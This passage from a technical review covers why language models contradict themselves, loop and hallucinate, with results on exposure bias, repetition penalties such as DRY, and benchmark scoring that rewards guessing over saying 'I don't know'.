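One test case begins with a speaker who likes watching baseball and basketball but does not like running. Under the ordinary model, the contradictory reply "I love running" had a perplexity of 25.5 and the consistent reply "I despise running" had 29.9, so the contradiction was more probable. After the new training, the contradictory reply had a perplexity of 226.9 and the consistent one 9.4. Li and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model favours contradictions because they share many words with the earlier sentence.

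The same thing happened across the test set, where the ordinary model assigned a neutral reply a higher probability than a contradictory one only 18% of the time, much worse than guessing. The new training raised this to 78%. With full conversations as context, the figure rose from 37% to 70%. General perplexity on dialogue rose only slightly, from 11.4 to 11.9.

These are large changes, but the test only compares the probabilities the model assigns to two given sentences. It doesn't measure how often the model contradicts itself in a free conversation. The ordinary model also had not trained on the inference pairs at all, so some of the improvement may come from the additional good examples, although the penalty more naturally explains why contradictions became so improbable.

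The contradiction data also add information that raw text lacks, since a corpus records what people said next but doesn't mark which replies would have been inconsistent. The experiment therefore shows that labelled bad examples can correct a weakness of likelihood training, at least in a small model, but not that a different loss on the same corpus would have been enough.

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. Their models were tiny by current standards, and developers still pretrain with plain cross-entropy in the recipe that Jurafsky and Martin describe. Preference alignment keeps the general idea of learning from bad responses as well as good ones, but it usually compares whole responses instead of penalising specific words.

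### Do small errors compound?

Welleck and colleagues object that the model is never trained on text it generated itself. This is a version of the exposure bias argument, according to which each mistake makes the next one more likely.

The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun has popularised a simpler argument in his lectures, which doesn't assume that one mistake makes others more likely. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 tokens are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%. On this view, any model that writes one token at a time will almost certainly go wrong if it writes for long enough.

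The multiplication is valid only if the chance of an error stays at 1% regardless of whether earlier tokens were correct. But errors may cluster. For example, a model could get every token wrong in one answer out of a hundred and make no errors in the rest. Its average error rate per token would also be 1%, but 99% of its answers would contain no errors, however long they were.

The argument also holds only if every error is permanent. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step while it is on track, and a 20% chance of returning at each step once it is off track. In the long run it is on track 0.20/0.21 of the time, or about 95%, and this figure doesn't fall as the text gets longer. One uncorrected error can ruin everything after it in a proof or a program, but in most prose there are many acceptable next words, and a writer can correct an earlier statement.

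Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) make a related reply in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The compounding argument assumes that the model is right 99% of the time at each step, so the network must have learned the task quite well. Software that checks the output and backs up after an error might then recover the right answer.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether text deteriorates in this way. They trained a network on Wikipedia articles and had it continue human-written text, text the model had written, human text with the words shuffled, and random words. If exposure bias were serious, human-written context should lead to much better continuations than model-written context, and the advantage should grow as the context gets longer.

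Giving the model its own text as context, instead of human text, made almost no difference to the quality of what it wrote next. The ratio between the two conditions' scores on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with human references, stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for contexts of 20 to 60 words. Shuffled human text had a larger effect. The score with normal text was 6% higher than with shuffled text at 20 words and 10% higher at 60. But even after shuffled text, the model went back to writing fairly normal sentences, which He and colleagues call self-recovery.

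The model mostly recovered fluency. In one sample, it continued its own text about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, by describing him as an instructor at "Moth City" who flew Japanese Zero fighters after the war. The continuation is in good English but obviously invented. BLEU can't detect this problem, and the main measure also doesn't capture whether a continuation agrees with the text before it. The experiment used plain sampling, which can break out of a repetition by chance, so it provides little evidence about loops under greedy decoding.

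In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reach the opposite conclusion. They report that errors accumulate and lower the quality of generated text, and that perplexity fails to reveal this. Perplexity misses the problem because researchers calculate it by scoring each prediction after human-written text. A model could therefore have an excellent perplexity and still respond badly to its own mistakes.

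Neither result shows that errors always grow. Whether they do depends on what counts as an error, how the model decodes, and how well the network can represent the text it is trained to imitate.

### Length matters more when the model cannot fit the data

The role of the network's limits is the subject of Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They begin with an earlier theorem by Dylan Foster and colleagues about the well-specified case, in which some available model matches the data distribution exactly. Training on n texts then gives a model whose distance from the data satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

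D² ≤ 2 ln (M/δ) / n

Here M is the number of candidate models, and D is the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions over whole texts are. With a million candidates, 10,000 training texts and δ = 1%, D is at most about 0.06. If someone scores the quality of each text from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most 0.06 below that of the real data. The length of the texts doesn't appear in the bound, so next-token training with cross-entropy need not amplify errors if the right model is among the candidates.

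Real networks are probably misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters reproduces the data exactly. If so, minimizing cross-entropy can produce a model much worse than the best one available, and the gap can grow with sequence length.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove this with an example that has only two candidate models. In a version with numbers, every correct answer has 100 tokens, all "a" for most prompts and all "b" for a rare kind that makes up 0.1% of the data. Model A is perfect except on the rare prompts, where it gives each "b" a probability of 10%. Model B is perfect on the rare prompts, but on another 23% of prompts it gets the first token wrong 20% of the time.

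Model A gives a wrong answer to about 0.1% of prompts, and Model B to 4.6%. But Model A has the higher average loss, about 0.23 compared with 0.05, because its loss on each rare prompt is 100 × ln 10, or about 230. Training with cross-entropy therefore selects Model B, which is wrong 46 times as often. More data wouldn't help, because these are the losses on unlimited data. If the answers had 200 tokens, Model A's loss would double while its error rate stayed the same, and cross-entropy could select a model with an even higher error rate than Model B.

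The same asymmetry can give a model that fabricates a better likelihood score than one that assigns very low probability to a small group of true statements, but here the penalties add up over a long answer.

Changing the loss helps only to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up separate losses for each token will, in some cases, produce a model whose squared distance from the data exceeds the best available by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. An estimator that compares whole sequences avoids this growth, but it takes too much computation to use in practice. For a simplified kind of language model, they show that no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better in general, if a standard assumption from cryptography holds.

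These are worst-case results, and the general lower bound uses a case where the best available model is already extremely close to the data. Rohatgi and colleagues also doubt whether their measure of misspecification suits language model pretraining. But the theorems clarify the dispute over compounding. Training a limited network with cross-entropy sometimes makes errors grow with length, an effect that writing one token at a time isn't enough to cause.

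### Missing the hard first step

Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a different failure, in which training never produces an accurate predictor. They test models on a simple puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must find the one that ends at a given goal.

For example, one path might run 7 → 12 → 45 → 3 and another 7 → 88 → 19 → 60. The model receives all the links in random order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 60. It has to write 7, 88, 19, 60. The easy method is to work backwards, since only 19 leads to 60 and only 88 leads to 19.

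Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict most of the answer. When it has to predict 19, the training text already contains 88, so it can look up the link that starts at 88. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. The shortcut fails only for 88 itself, because several links start at 7. Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later tokens no longer trains it to work backwards, so it has to learn the entire method from its errors on that one token.

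They trained three networks on 200,000 of these puzzles: a small Transformer, GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture. All three did about as well as picking a path at random, solving about 49% of new puzzles with two paths, 19–20% with five and 8–10% with ten. The loss hardly reflects this. With two paths of 19 steps each, a model that guesses the first step and gets the rest right has an average loss of only 0.04 per step.

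Two further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models followed that path to its end at least 95% of the time on puzzles with up to ten paths, whether or not it led to the goal. Models trained on answers written backwards, from goal to start, solved more than 96% of the same puzzles. The networks can therefore represent a solution, but they didn't learn it from ordinary left-to-right training.

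The model goes wrong at the first step and then makes almost no further mistakes, so this failure has little to do with compounding error. Given the correct first step, the small Transformer usually completed the path, even one of length 40. A checking program could reject a wrong path, but the network's probabilities wouldn't help it choose a better one. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) points out that first-step failure and compounding error can still occur together, because a wrong first choice becomes the context for everything that follows.

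The result is also consistent with the chain rule. A perfect next-token predictor would give the right first step a probability of one and have the lowest possible loss, but training may not reach that predictor when an easier pattern accounts for most of the answer.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. An author may plan a character's secret before writing the scenes it explains, but a model can learn to predict the later explanation from those scenes without learning to plan them. It might then invent a conflict and contrive a resolution. They haven't tested this, and the puzzle itself doesn't produce loops or contradictions.

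When the earlier steps were hidden during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path at once, GPT-2 Large solved some of the puzzles almost perfectly but failed completely on others. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy worked inconsistently. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test larger models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. Because backwards training succeeded, a simpler way around the failure may be to have the model write out the route from the goal before answering, so that it no longer has to guess the first step.

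## The view that decoding and training data cause repetition

Some researchers attribute repetition loops to decoders that search for the most probable text, and others to repetition in the human-written training data. Unlikelihood training reduces loops by changing the loss, but that doesn't prove the original loss caused them.

### The most probable text is rarely a typical one

*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the case against decoding with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, which is 11 million times the probability of any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, so one of them comes up about 8% of the time, while 100 heads practically never does.

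Even with a perfect model of this coin, greedy decoding would produce a repetition loop of 100 "heads". *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) applies this idea to language by proposing that human-like text carries close to the average amount of information, measured as the text's total cross-entropy loss. Text that is much more or much less predictable than average would then seem unnatural.

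The coin analogy is imperfect because each toss is independent of the ones before it. A language model predicts each token from the earlier text, and people rarely write the same sentence ten times in a row. A perfect language model's most probable text might well be dull, but the analogy doesn't show that it would be a loop.

### Probability and repetition in GPT-2's output

Holtzman and colleagues compared human text with text from GPT-2 Large. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens by continuing the openings of web documents, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The table gives some of their results, with perplexity converted into the geometric mean probability per token. "Top 40" means sampling only from the 40 most probable tokens.

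| Text | Average probability per token | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 0.67 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 0.68 | 28.94% |
| Top 40, temperature 0.7 | 0.29 | 8.86% |
| Top 40 | 0.15 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 0.04 | 0.22% |

The model assigns the average token from beam search about eight times the probability it assigns the average token in human text. Human writing seldom stays predictable for several words in a row, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

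Beam search can miss the most probable text, but a more thorough search is unlikely to find better text. The model already assigns human text a much lower probability than the loops, so searching for even more probable text would lead further away from human text. When Holtzman and colleagues widened the beam to 64 partial texts or more, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the opening.

Nucleus sampling came closest to human text in average probability. Unlike a fixed cut-off, it changes the number of candidates with the context. Hundreds of words can reasonably follow some openings and only one or two can follow others, so a fixed limit of 40 tokens is sometimes too strict and sometimes too loose. On a measure that combines human judgements with the model's probabilities, nucleus sampling scored 0.97, plain sampling 0.67 and sampling from the top 40 tokens 0.19. A limit of 640 tokens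 scored 0.94, so a well-chosen fixed limit did almost as well as nucleus sampling.

### When better search gives worse translations

Machine translation is a stricter test because the source sentence limits which outputs are good. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors, in which the decoder fails to find the highest-scoring output, from model errors, in which the model scores a worse translation above a better one.

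Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, removed search errors by using an exact search. Each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so the search can discard a partial translation, and all its continuations, once it is less probable than a complete translation already found. This makes exact search feasible, though too slow for everyday use.

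In a test on 2,169 sentences translated from English to German, greedy decoding missed the model's most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences and beam search for 57.7%. Their translations were still reasonable, with BLEU scores of 29.3 and 30.3. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1, and for 51.8% of the sentences that translation was empty.

An empty output can score highest because it needs only one token, the end-of-sentence marker. If a good 20-word translation has an average probability of 0.7 per word, its total probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so an empty output with a probability of 0.001 scores higher. The problem grows with length, and for sentences of more than 40 tokens the highest-scoring translation was almost always empty.

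Exact search did badly because it compared translations of different lengths, not because highly probable translations are bad in general. On a subset of the sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne forced exact search to produce outputs of the same length as beam search, and both scored 37.0. When they forced it to match the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9.

Stahlberg and Byrne call the empty translations a model error, and find it unsatisfactory that a translation system should depend on its decoder's mistakes. But even a perfect model could rate an empty translation as the most probable output. If one training example in a thousand had an empty translation by accident, an accurate model would give an empty output a probability of 0.001, which could be higher than that of any single good translation. The experiment is strong evidence against searching for the most probable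 output, whether or not the model's probabilities are correct.

### Sampling typical words

Meister and colleagues' method goes further than nucleus sampling by also limiting how predictable a word can be. At each step, it favours words whose information content is close to the average for that position. Jurafsky and Martin give probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for", and these put the average information content at 1.21. The information content of "all" is 0.82 and that of "the" is 1.11, so the method ranks "the" first although "all" is more probable, and a strict setting would exclude "all".

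In summarisation and story writing, locally typical sampling matched nucleus and top-k sampling in quality and reduced repetition to about the human level. Meister and colleagues think a model's good perplexity suggests that its probabilities are largely sound, so they doubt that the training objective or the architecture must be at fault.

### Does sampling correct the model or hide its errors?

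The need for these methods is evidence that the model's probabilities are poor. If a model matched the distribution of human text exactly, plain sampling would produce human-like text with the same perplexity as human writing. In Holtzman's experiment, the sampled text had a perplexity of 22.7 and the human text 12.4. Meister and colleagues also attribute the failure of plain sampling to a mismatch between the model and real language.

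*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) describes existing sampling methods as "post-editing" the model's probabilities. These methods do not change the network, so if it gives a repeated phrase too much probability, sampling makes the model less likely to get stuck repeating it but does not correct the overestimate.

Holtzman and colleagues found what looks like such an overestimate. Each time they repeated a phrase in GPT-2's context, the model assigned a higher probability to another repetition. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. The decoding method determines whether a text enters a loop, but the rising probability comes from the network.

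They also partly blame predicting one word at a time, which they think will favour generic language however large the model is. The chain rule weakens this part of their argument, since a perfect next-word predictor would reproduce people's tendency to avoid stating the obvious. Their results suggest that the objective's ideal solution would not favour generic language, but they don't rule out that a real network trained on it would.

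### Words that many other words lead to

Fu and colleagues look for the cause of repetition in language itself. They start with a simplified model that chooses each word using only the previous word, so under greedy decoding every word has exactly one successor. Because the vocabulary is finite, text that doesn't reach the end marker must eventually return to a word it has already used, and from there it repeats the same cycle forever.

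With sampling, a return to an earlier word needn't start a cycle, so they define an average repetition probability:

R = Σ tr(B²ᵏ) / sᵏ

The sum runs over loop lengths k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. B is the table of probabilities for moving from one word to another, s is the average number of words that can follow a given word, and tr(B²ᵏ) adds up each word's probability of recurring after 2k steps. That probability is at least the chance of going round a k-word loop twice. Dividing by sᵏ makes a loop count for less when there are many other ways to continue.

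One of their upper bounds on R rises with a word's inflow, the sum of the probabilities with which all other words lead to it. If "in" follows "involved", "interested" and "resulted" with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, these three words alone give it an inflow of 2.4. Many different words can come after a high-inflow word, and the text can still return to it soon. Fu and colleagues argue that high inflow causes repetition, not high frequency as such.

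Their remedy is to merge pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens before training. In a language model trained on Wikipedia, this gave a repetition score of 0.156, compared with 0.195 for nucleus sampling, when both methods were tuned to similar perplexity. Human raters scored the two methods almost the same on repetition, at 3.40 and 3.38. The paper's sample from the new model still contains three nearly identical sentences, which describe a battalion joining Operation Iraqi Freedom in January, March and April 1971.

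The theory also depends heavily on a model that remembers only the previous word. Fu and colleagues extend it to ordinary language models by assuming that these models' predictions differ from the simple model's only by small random deviations. This assumption is doubtful because ordinary models can copy a whole sentence from several paragraphs earlier.

### Training on more and less repetitive text

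In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested the data explanation by varying how repetitive the training text was. (They are not the Li and colleagues who penalised contradictions in dialogue.) They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and medical papers, and sorted the passages in each by the share of two-word sequences that were repeats. They then divided each collection into six parts of equal word count and trained a small GPT-2 model on each part.

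Li and colleagues found that in all five collections, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text under greedy decoding, and they report a strong correlation. But sorting the training text by repetition may also sort it by subject and style, since a list of sports results probably repeats more phrases than an essay does. The experiment alone can't separate the effect of repetition from the effects of subject and style.

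In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the text the same but restricted the model's access to repetition. GPT-2 uses attention to draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. During training, the researchers hid 60% of the repeated two-word sequences from attention, so the model had to predict what followed without them. For comparison, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words from another model.

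| Training on Wikipedia | Repeated two-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 21.98 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.50 |
| Repeated sequences hidden | 9.8% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 3.6% | – |

Hiding repetitions reduced looping far more than hiding random words did, and the results on court opinions and web pages were similar. This is good causal evidence that GPT-2 learns to loop partly by learning to reuse earlier phrases.

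A model trained without copying has higher perplexity because copying helps predict real text. In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues hid earlier mentions from an ordinary model and checked how its predictions changed. Words tied to the subject became noticeably less probable, while grammatical words and stock phrases such as "pair of" were hardly affected. For example, an article about the European lobster, *Homarus gammarus*, keeps using the abbreviation "H. gammarus", and the first mention makes the later ones easier to predict.

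### Can repetition in the data explain the other theories?

Li and colleagues argue that rival remedies work because they penalise repetition in the training data. They tested this on Fu's method of merging words. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that repeated within a passage left 43.6% repeats, nearly as few as the 41.9% left by merging all of them. Merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs left 52.4%, which was worse than ordinary training.

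They also tested ScaleGrad, a training method that, like unlikelihood training, discourages words that have already appeared. Applying it to all words reduced repeats from 47.1% to 12.5%. Applying it only to words in repeated sequences, 19% of the total, reduced repeats to 17.5%, while applying it to a random 19% of words reduced them to 23.0%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on targeting repetitions. The evidence for inflow as a common explanation is much stronger than the evidence for the likelihood objective.

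Li and colleagues call the maximum-likelihood objective a superficial explanation for repetition, because they also used it to train a model with repetitions hidden, and that model rarely looped. However, they had to withhold part of the context to get that result. When the full context is available, copying lowers the cross-entropy loss on repetitive human text, so the data and the objective together favour a network that copies.

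The data also can't explain the amount of repetition. People repeated 3.6% of two-word sequences in the Wikipedia test, while the ordinary model repeated 47.1%. A model that imitated the data faithfully would have repeated about as much as people did. Repetition fell sharply in Holtzman's experiment when the same network sampled its words, so greedy decoding probably causes much of the difference.

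Fine-tuning data also affect repetition. Llama 2 repeated 47.8% of two-word sequences before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition, it repeated 15.1%. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia sentences in the same format, it repeated 54.1%. Alpaca differs from Wikipedia in many other ways, so its low repetition may not be the only reason for the improvement.

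Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models that other developers had trained on the same corpus, the Pile. She gave each model two random tokens, took its most probable next token, and then repeated the step using only the latest two tokens. One token ended up repeating forever for 43% of starting pairs with Pythia-160M and 5% with GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size. Larger GPT-Neo models often reached the newline token, as the Pythia models did, but then moved on to other tokens.

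The same corpus and a similar size can produce different loops, so the architecture or the training procedure may also matter. The test also found little support for inflow. The tokens where the models ended up had high inflow, but not when compared with other tokens of similar frequency. These results describe models with a two-token context and no prompt, and Vera Zúñiga reports that adding nine tokens of context can change them greatly. The results don't refute Li's experiments, which changed the training.

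### Repetition penalties

Whatever causes repetition, developers need a way to stop loops in finished models. A looping model may continue until it reaches its length limit. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *DharmaOCR* that one such request can nearly double the computing time for a group of requests.

The usual remedy lowers the raw scores of words that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each such word's score, and a frequency penalty subtracts more for each earlier use. Another method forbids any sequence of a chosen length from appearing twice. All of these can interfere with necessary repetition, such as repeated names, line breaks and table labels.

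DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would extend a copy of an earlier passage. If the last n tokens match an earlier stretch of text, DRY subtracts

0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻²

from the raw score of the token that came next on that occasion. (These are common default settings, and matches shorter than two tokens carry no penalty.) A two-token match costs 0.8, a five-token match 4.3 and a ten-token match about 70. Subtracting 4.3 divides the token's odds by about 73. To protect formatting, DRY stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, and never penalises those tokens.

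In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested DRY on three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. DRY reduced the share of tokens that extended a copy of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%, while a standard repetition penalty reduced it to 8.3%. Random changes made equally often had almost no effect, so DRY works because it matches repeated text.

### When a loop has no exit

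In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) studied why models can't leave a loop once it has started. They found that nucleus sampling, which helps prevent loops, can also make them permanent.

If the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.95, plain sampling leaves the loop 5% of the time. But nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 reaches its threshold with that token alone, so it discards all the others and the loop is certain to continue. Chen and Wang call this a lock. They tested eleven models on sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times. With p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked through the last ten repetitions, depending on the model, compared with none under plain sampling.

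Yet removing the cut-off often makes little difference. With Qwen3-4B's recommended settings, 59 of 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, looped until the 3,000-token limit. With no cut-off, 53 still did at the same temperature of 0.6, and 24 did at temperature 1. After 200 repetitions, the odds in favour of the next loop token were typically about 400 to 1 in one Llama model and tens of millions to 1 in one Gemma model. Sampling can do little to break loops at these odds, which supports the view that decoding only hides part of the problem.

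A penalty with a fixed maximum may also be too weak. If the loop token has a probability of 0.99, a presence penalty of 1 reduces it to about 0.97, which is still above the threshold of 0.9. A penalty that keeps growing will eventually push the probability below the threshold, so the model can leave the loop, as long as words that haven't appeared yet retain some probability.

DRY's penalty normally grows with the length of the match, but to protect formatting, colons and line breaks interrupt the matching, so a loop that contains one every few tokens never builds a long match. The penalty can't exceed 4.3 with at most six tokens between breaks, but it can reach 13.1 with eight, enough to divide the repeated token's odds by about 500,000. Chen and Wang tested this by inserting colons into repeated text at different intervals. Under DRY, 61% of the locked passages stayed locked when the longest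 stretch between colons was six tokens, but only 0.2% did when it was eight. None stayed locked when they used semicolons, which don't interrupt the matching.

This weakness matters because loops are most common in structured output, where such breaks are frequent. When six models wrote freely, all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop had stretches of seven tokens or fewer. In tests of two models, turning off the protection removed the loops but roughly halved the share of valid files in JSON, a common data format.

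Chen and Wang's solution counts how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, including any breaks, and triples the penalty with each further repeat. Across 1,800 structured outputs from five models, adding this to DRY reduced the number that looped until they hit the length limit from 150 to zero.

### What the penalties cost

DRY doesn't distinguish a loop from a formula that a proof needs to reuse. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 83.0% to 68.8% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 50.2% to 38.8%. In one case, Qwen derived (a + 5)(b + 2) correctly, then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. Many of the other answers that became wrong with DRY were cut off at the length limit.

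Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss on Llama-3-70B, which solved about 92% of the easier problems in GSM8K with or without DRY. Their version searched only the last 1,024 tokens for matches, but Qwen still lost 9.2 points on MATH-500 when Chen and Wang used the same limit. The results may differ because Llama is larger or because the GSM8K problems are easier, but nobody has yet compared both models on the same harder test.

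Replacing DRY's length-based penalty with the new count restored accuracy to about its original level, and only one of the 1,800 structured outputs looped to the limit. But copying on request remained difficult. When Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B to repeat given passages exactly, it succeeded in 126 of 160 attempts with its normal settings, 29 with DRY and 76 with the count alone.

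## The view that later training and grading keep hallucination alive

The lower bound on fabrication applies only to base models, and developers can train an assistant to say "I don't know". Yet finished assistants still invent facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is partly because most tests, and much of the training after pretraining, reward guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while "I don't know" never earns one. However unsure the model is, some answer has at least a small chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know."

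The effect is visible on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost four times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2.

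Suppose that a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with a probability p of being right expects p − L(1 − p) points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, t is 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 80%, answering earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average. At 70%, it loses 0.2. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50% and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which would actually give a threshold of 67%.)

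A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for "I don't know". If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a test-taker should again answer only when more than 75% confident. Some human exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

### What popular benchmarks reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from influential leaderboards. Nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the mathematics tests MATH and Omni-MATH, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers dozens of fields. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, admitting uncertainty scores the same as submitting a patch that doesn't work.

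The tenth, WildBench, uses real conversations and has a language model grade each response from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a fair response with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

The survey was small, and some tests do reward abstention. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose correct answer is "unknown". Kalai and colleagues think such tests can't outweigh the accuracy figures that developers publish and compare, so they want to change how the main tests are scored instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

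### Stating the scoring rule

They propose an "open rubric", which tells the model how the test will score errors and abstentions. In February 2026 they studied how this would affect a developer's decision to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, the model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains.

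They tested four leading models of the time on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the model alone, and the figure after it is for the model with the consistency check. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
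| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a stated rule, the check removed about two-thirds of three models' errors and a third of Claude's. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it.

The researchers then added the rule to each question, with rewards for abstaining of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the reward rose, and the check improved every model's score at every setting. But the models were still overconfident. At the two highest settings, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

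The check improved scores when errors were penalised, even if the question didn't mention the penalty. With an unstated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty mainly helped models without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The gain at a penalty of zero is weaker evidence because the method was different. The instructions did not allow the models to abstain, so the researchers had them choose the better of their two answers. Scores rose by only 0.01 or 0.02.

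Telling a cautious model to guess can also reveal knowledge that a standard accuracy score misses. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. GPT-5-mini's rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to almost 77%.

### Why a good assistant should not be calibrated like a base model

Suppose a network assigns a 60% probability to the right answer, and the user wants an answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be correct. A calibrated base model would give that answer in about 60% of samples. A good assistant would respond "I don't know" every time. Always responding this way makes the assistant badly calibrated in the sense of the theorem, but it still needs the accurate 60% estimate to decide correctly.

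In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues call the desired skill behavioural calibration, which means giving the most useful response that meets the stated confidence threshold. An auditor could test for it by comparing a model's correct and wrong answers at several thresholds.

Accurate statements of confidence aren't enough to prevent fabrication either. Humanity's Last Exam also reports how far models' stated confidence differs from their accuracy. A model that answered every question wrongly, but stated 0% confidence each time, would score perfectly on that measure.

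A loss of calibration after post-training could therefore reflect either sensible abstention or overconfidence. Evidence from open models mostly points to overconfidence.

### How post-training changes confidence

OpenAI's plots showed that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to open questions. They sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not reliably so.

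Their explanation builds on the pressure towards calibration in pretraining. To correct its confidence in a whole answer, the model has to adjust its first words, so it must predict which answer it will give. This is difficult when it reasons step by step before answering, and base models also lost their calibration when they did so. Post-training with other objectives removes the pressure to make this correction.

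*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, and the tuned models gave between 560 and 2,061.

The increase happened partly because the tuned models gave more high-confidence answers, both correct and incorrect. But the share of those answers that were wrong also rose, from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the tuned ones. A well-calibrated model would get at most about 5% wrong at that level of confidence.

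Chat formatting explains only some of this. In a separate comparison of three models, Huang and colleagues gave the tuned and base versions the same plain prompts, and the tuned versions still made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors.

About two-thirds of the tuned models' high-confidence errors were also stable, meaning that the models kept giving the same invented answer when the researchers sampled ten more responses. A consistency check like the one Kalai and colleagues used would often miss these errors, because it catches errors only when the model's answers differ.

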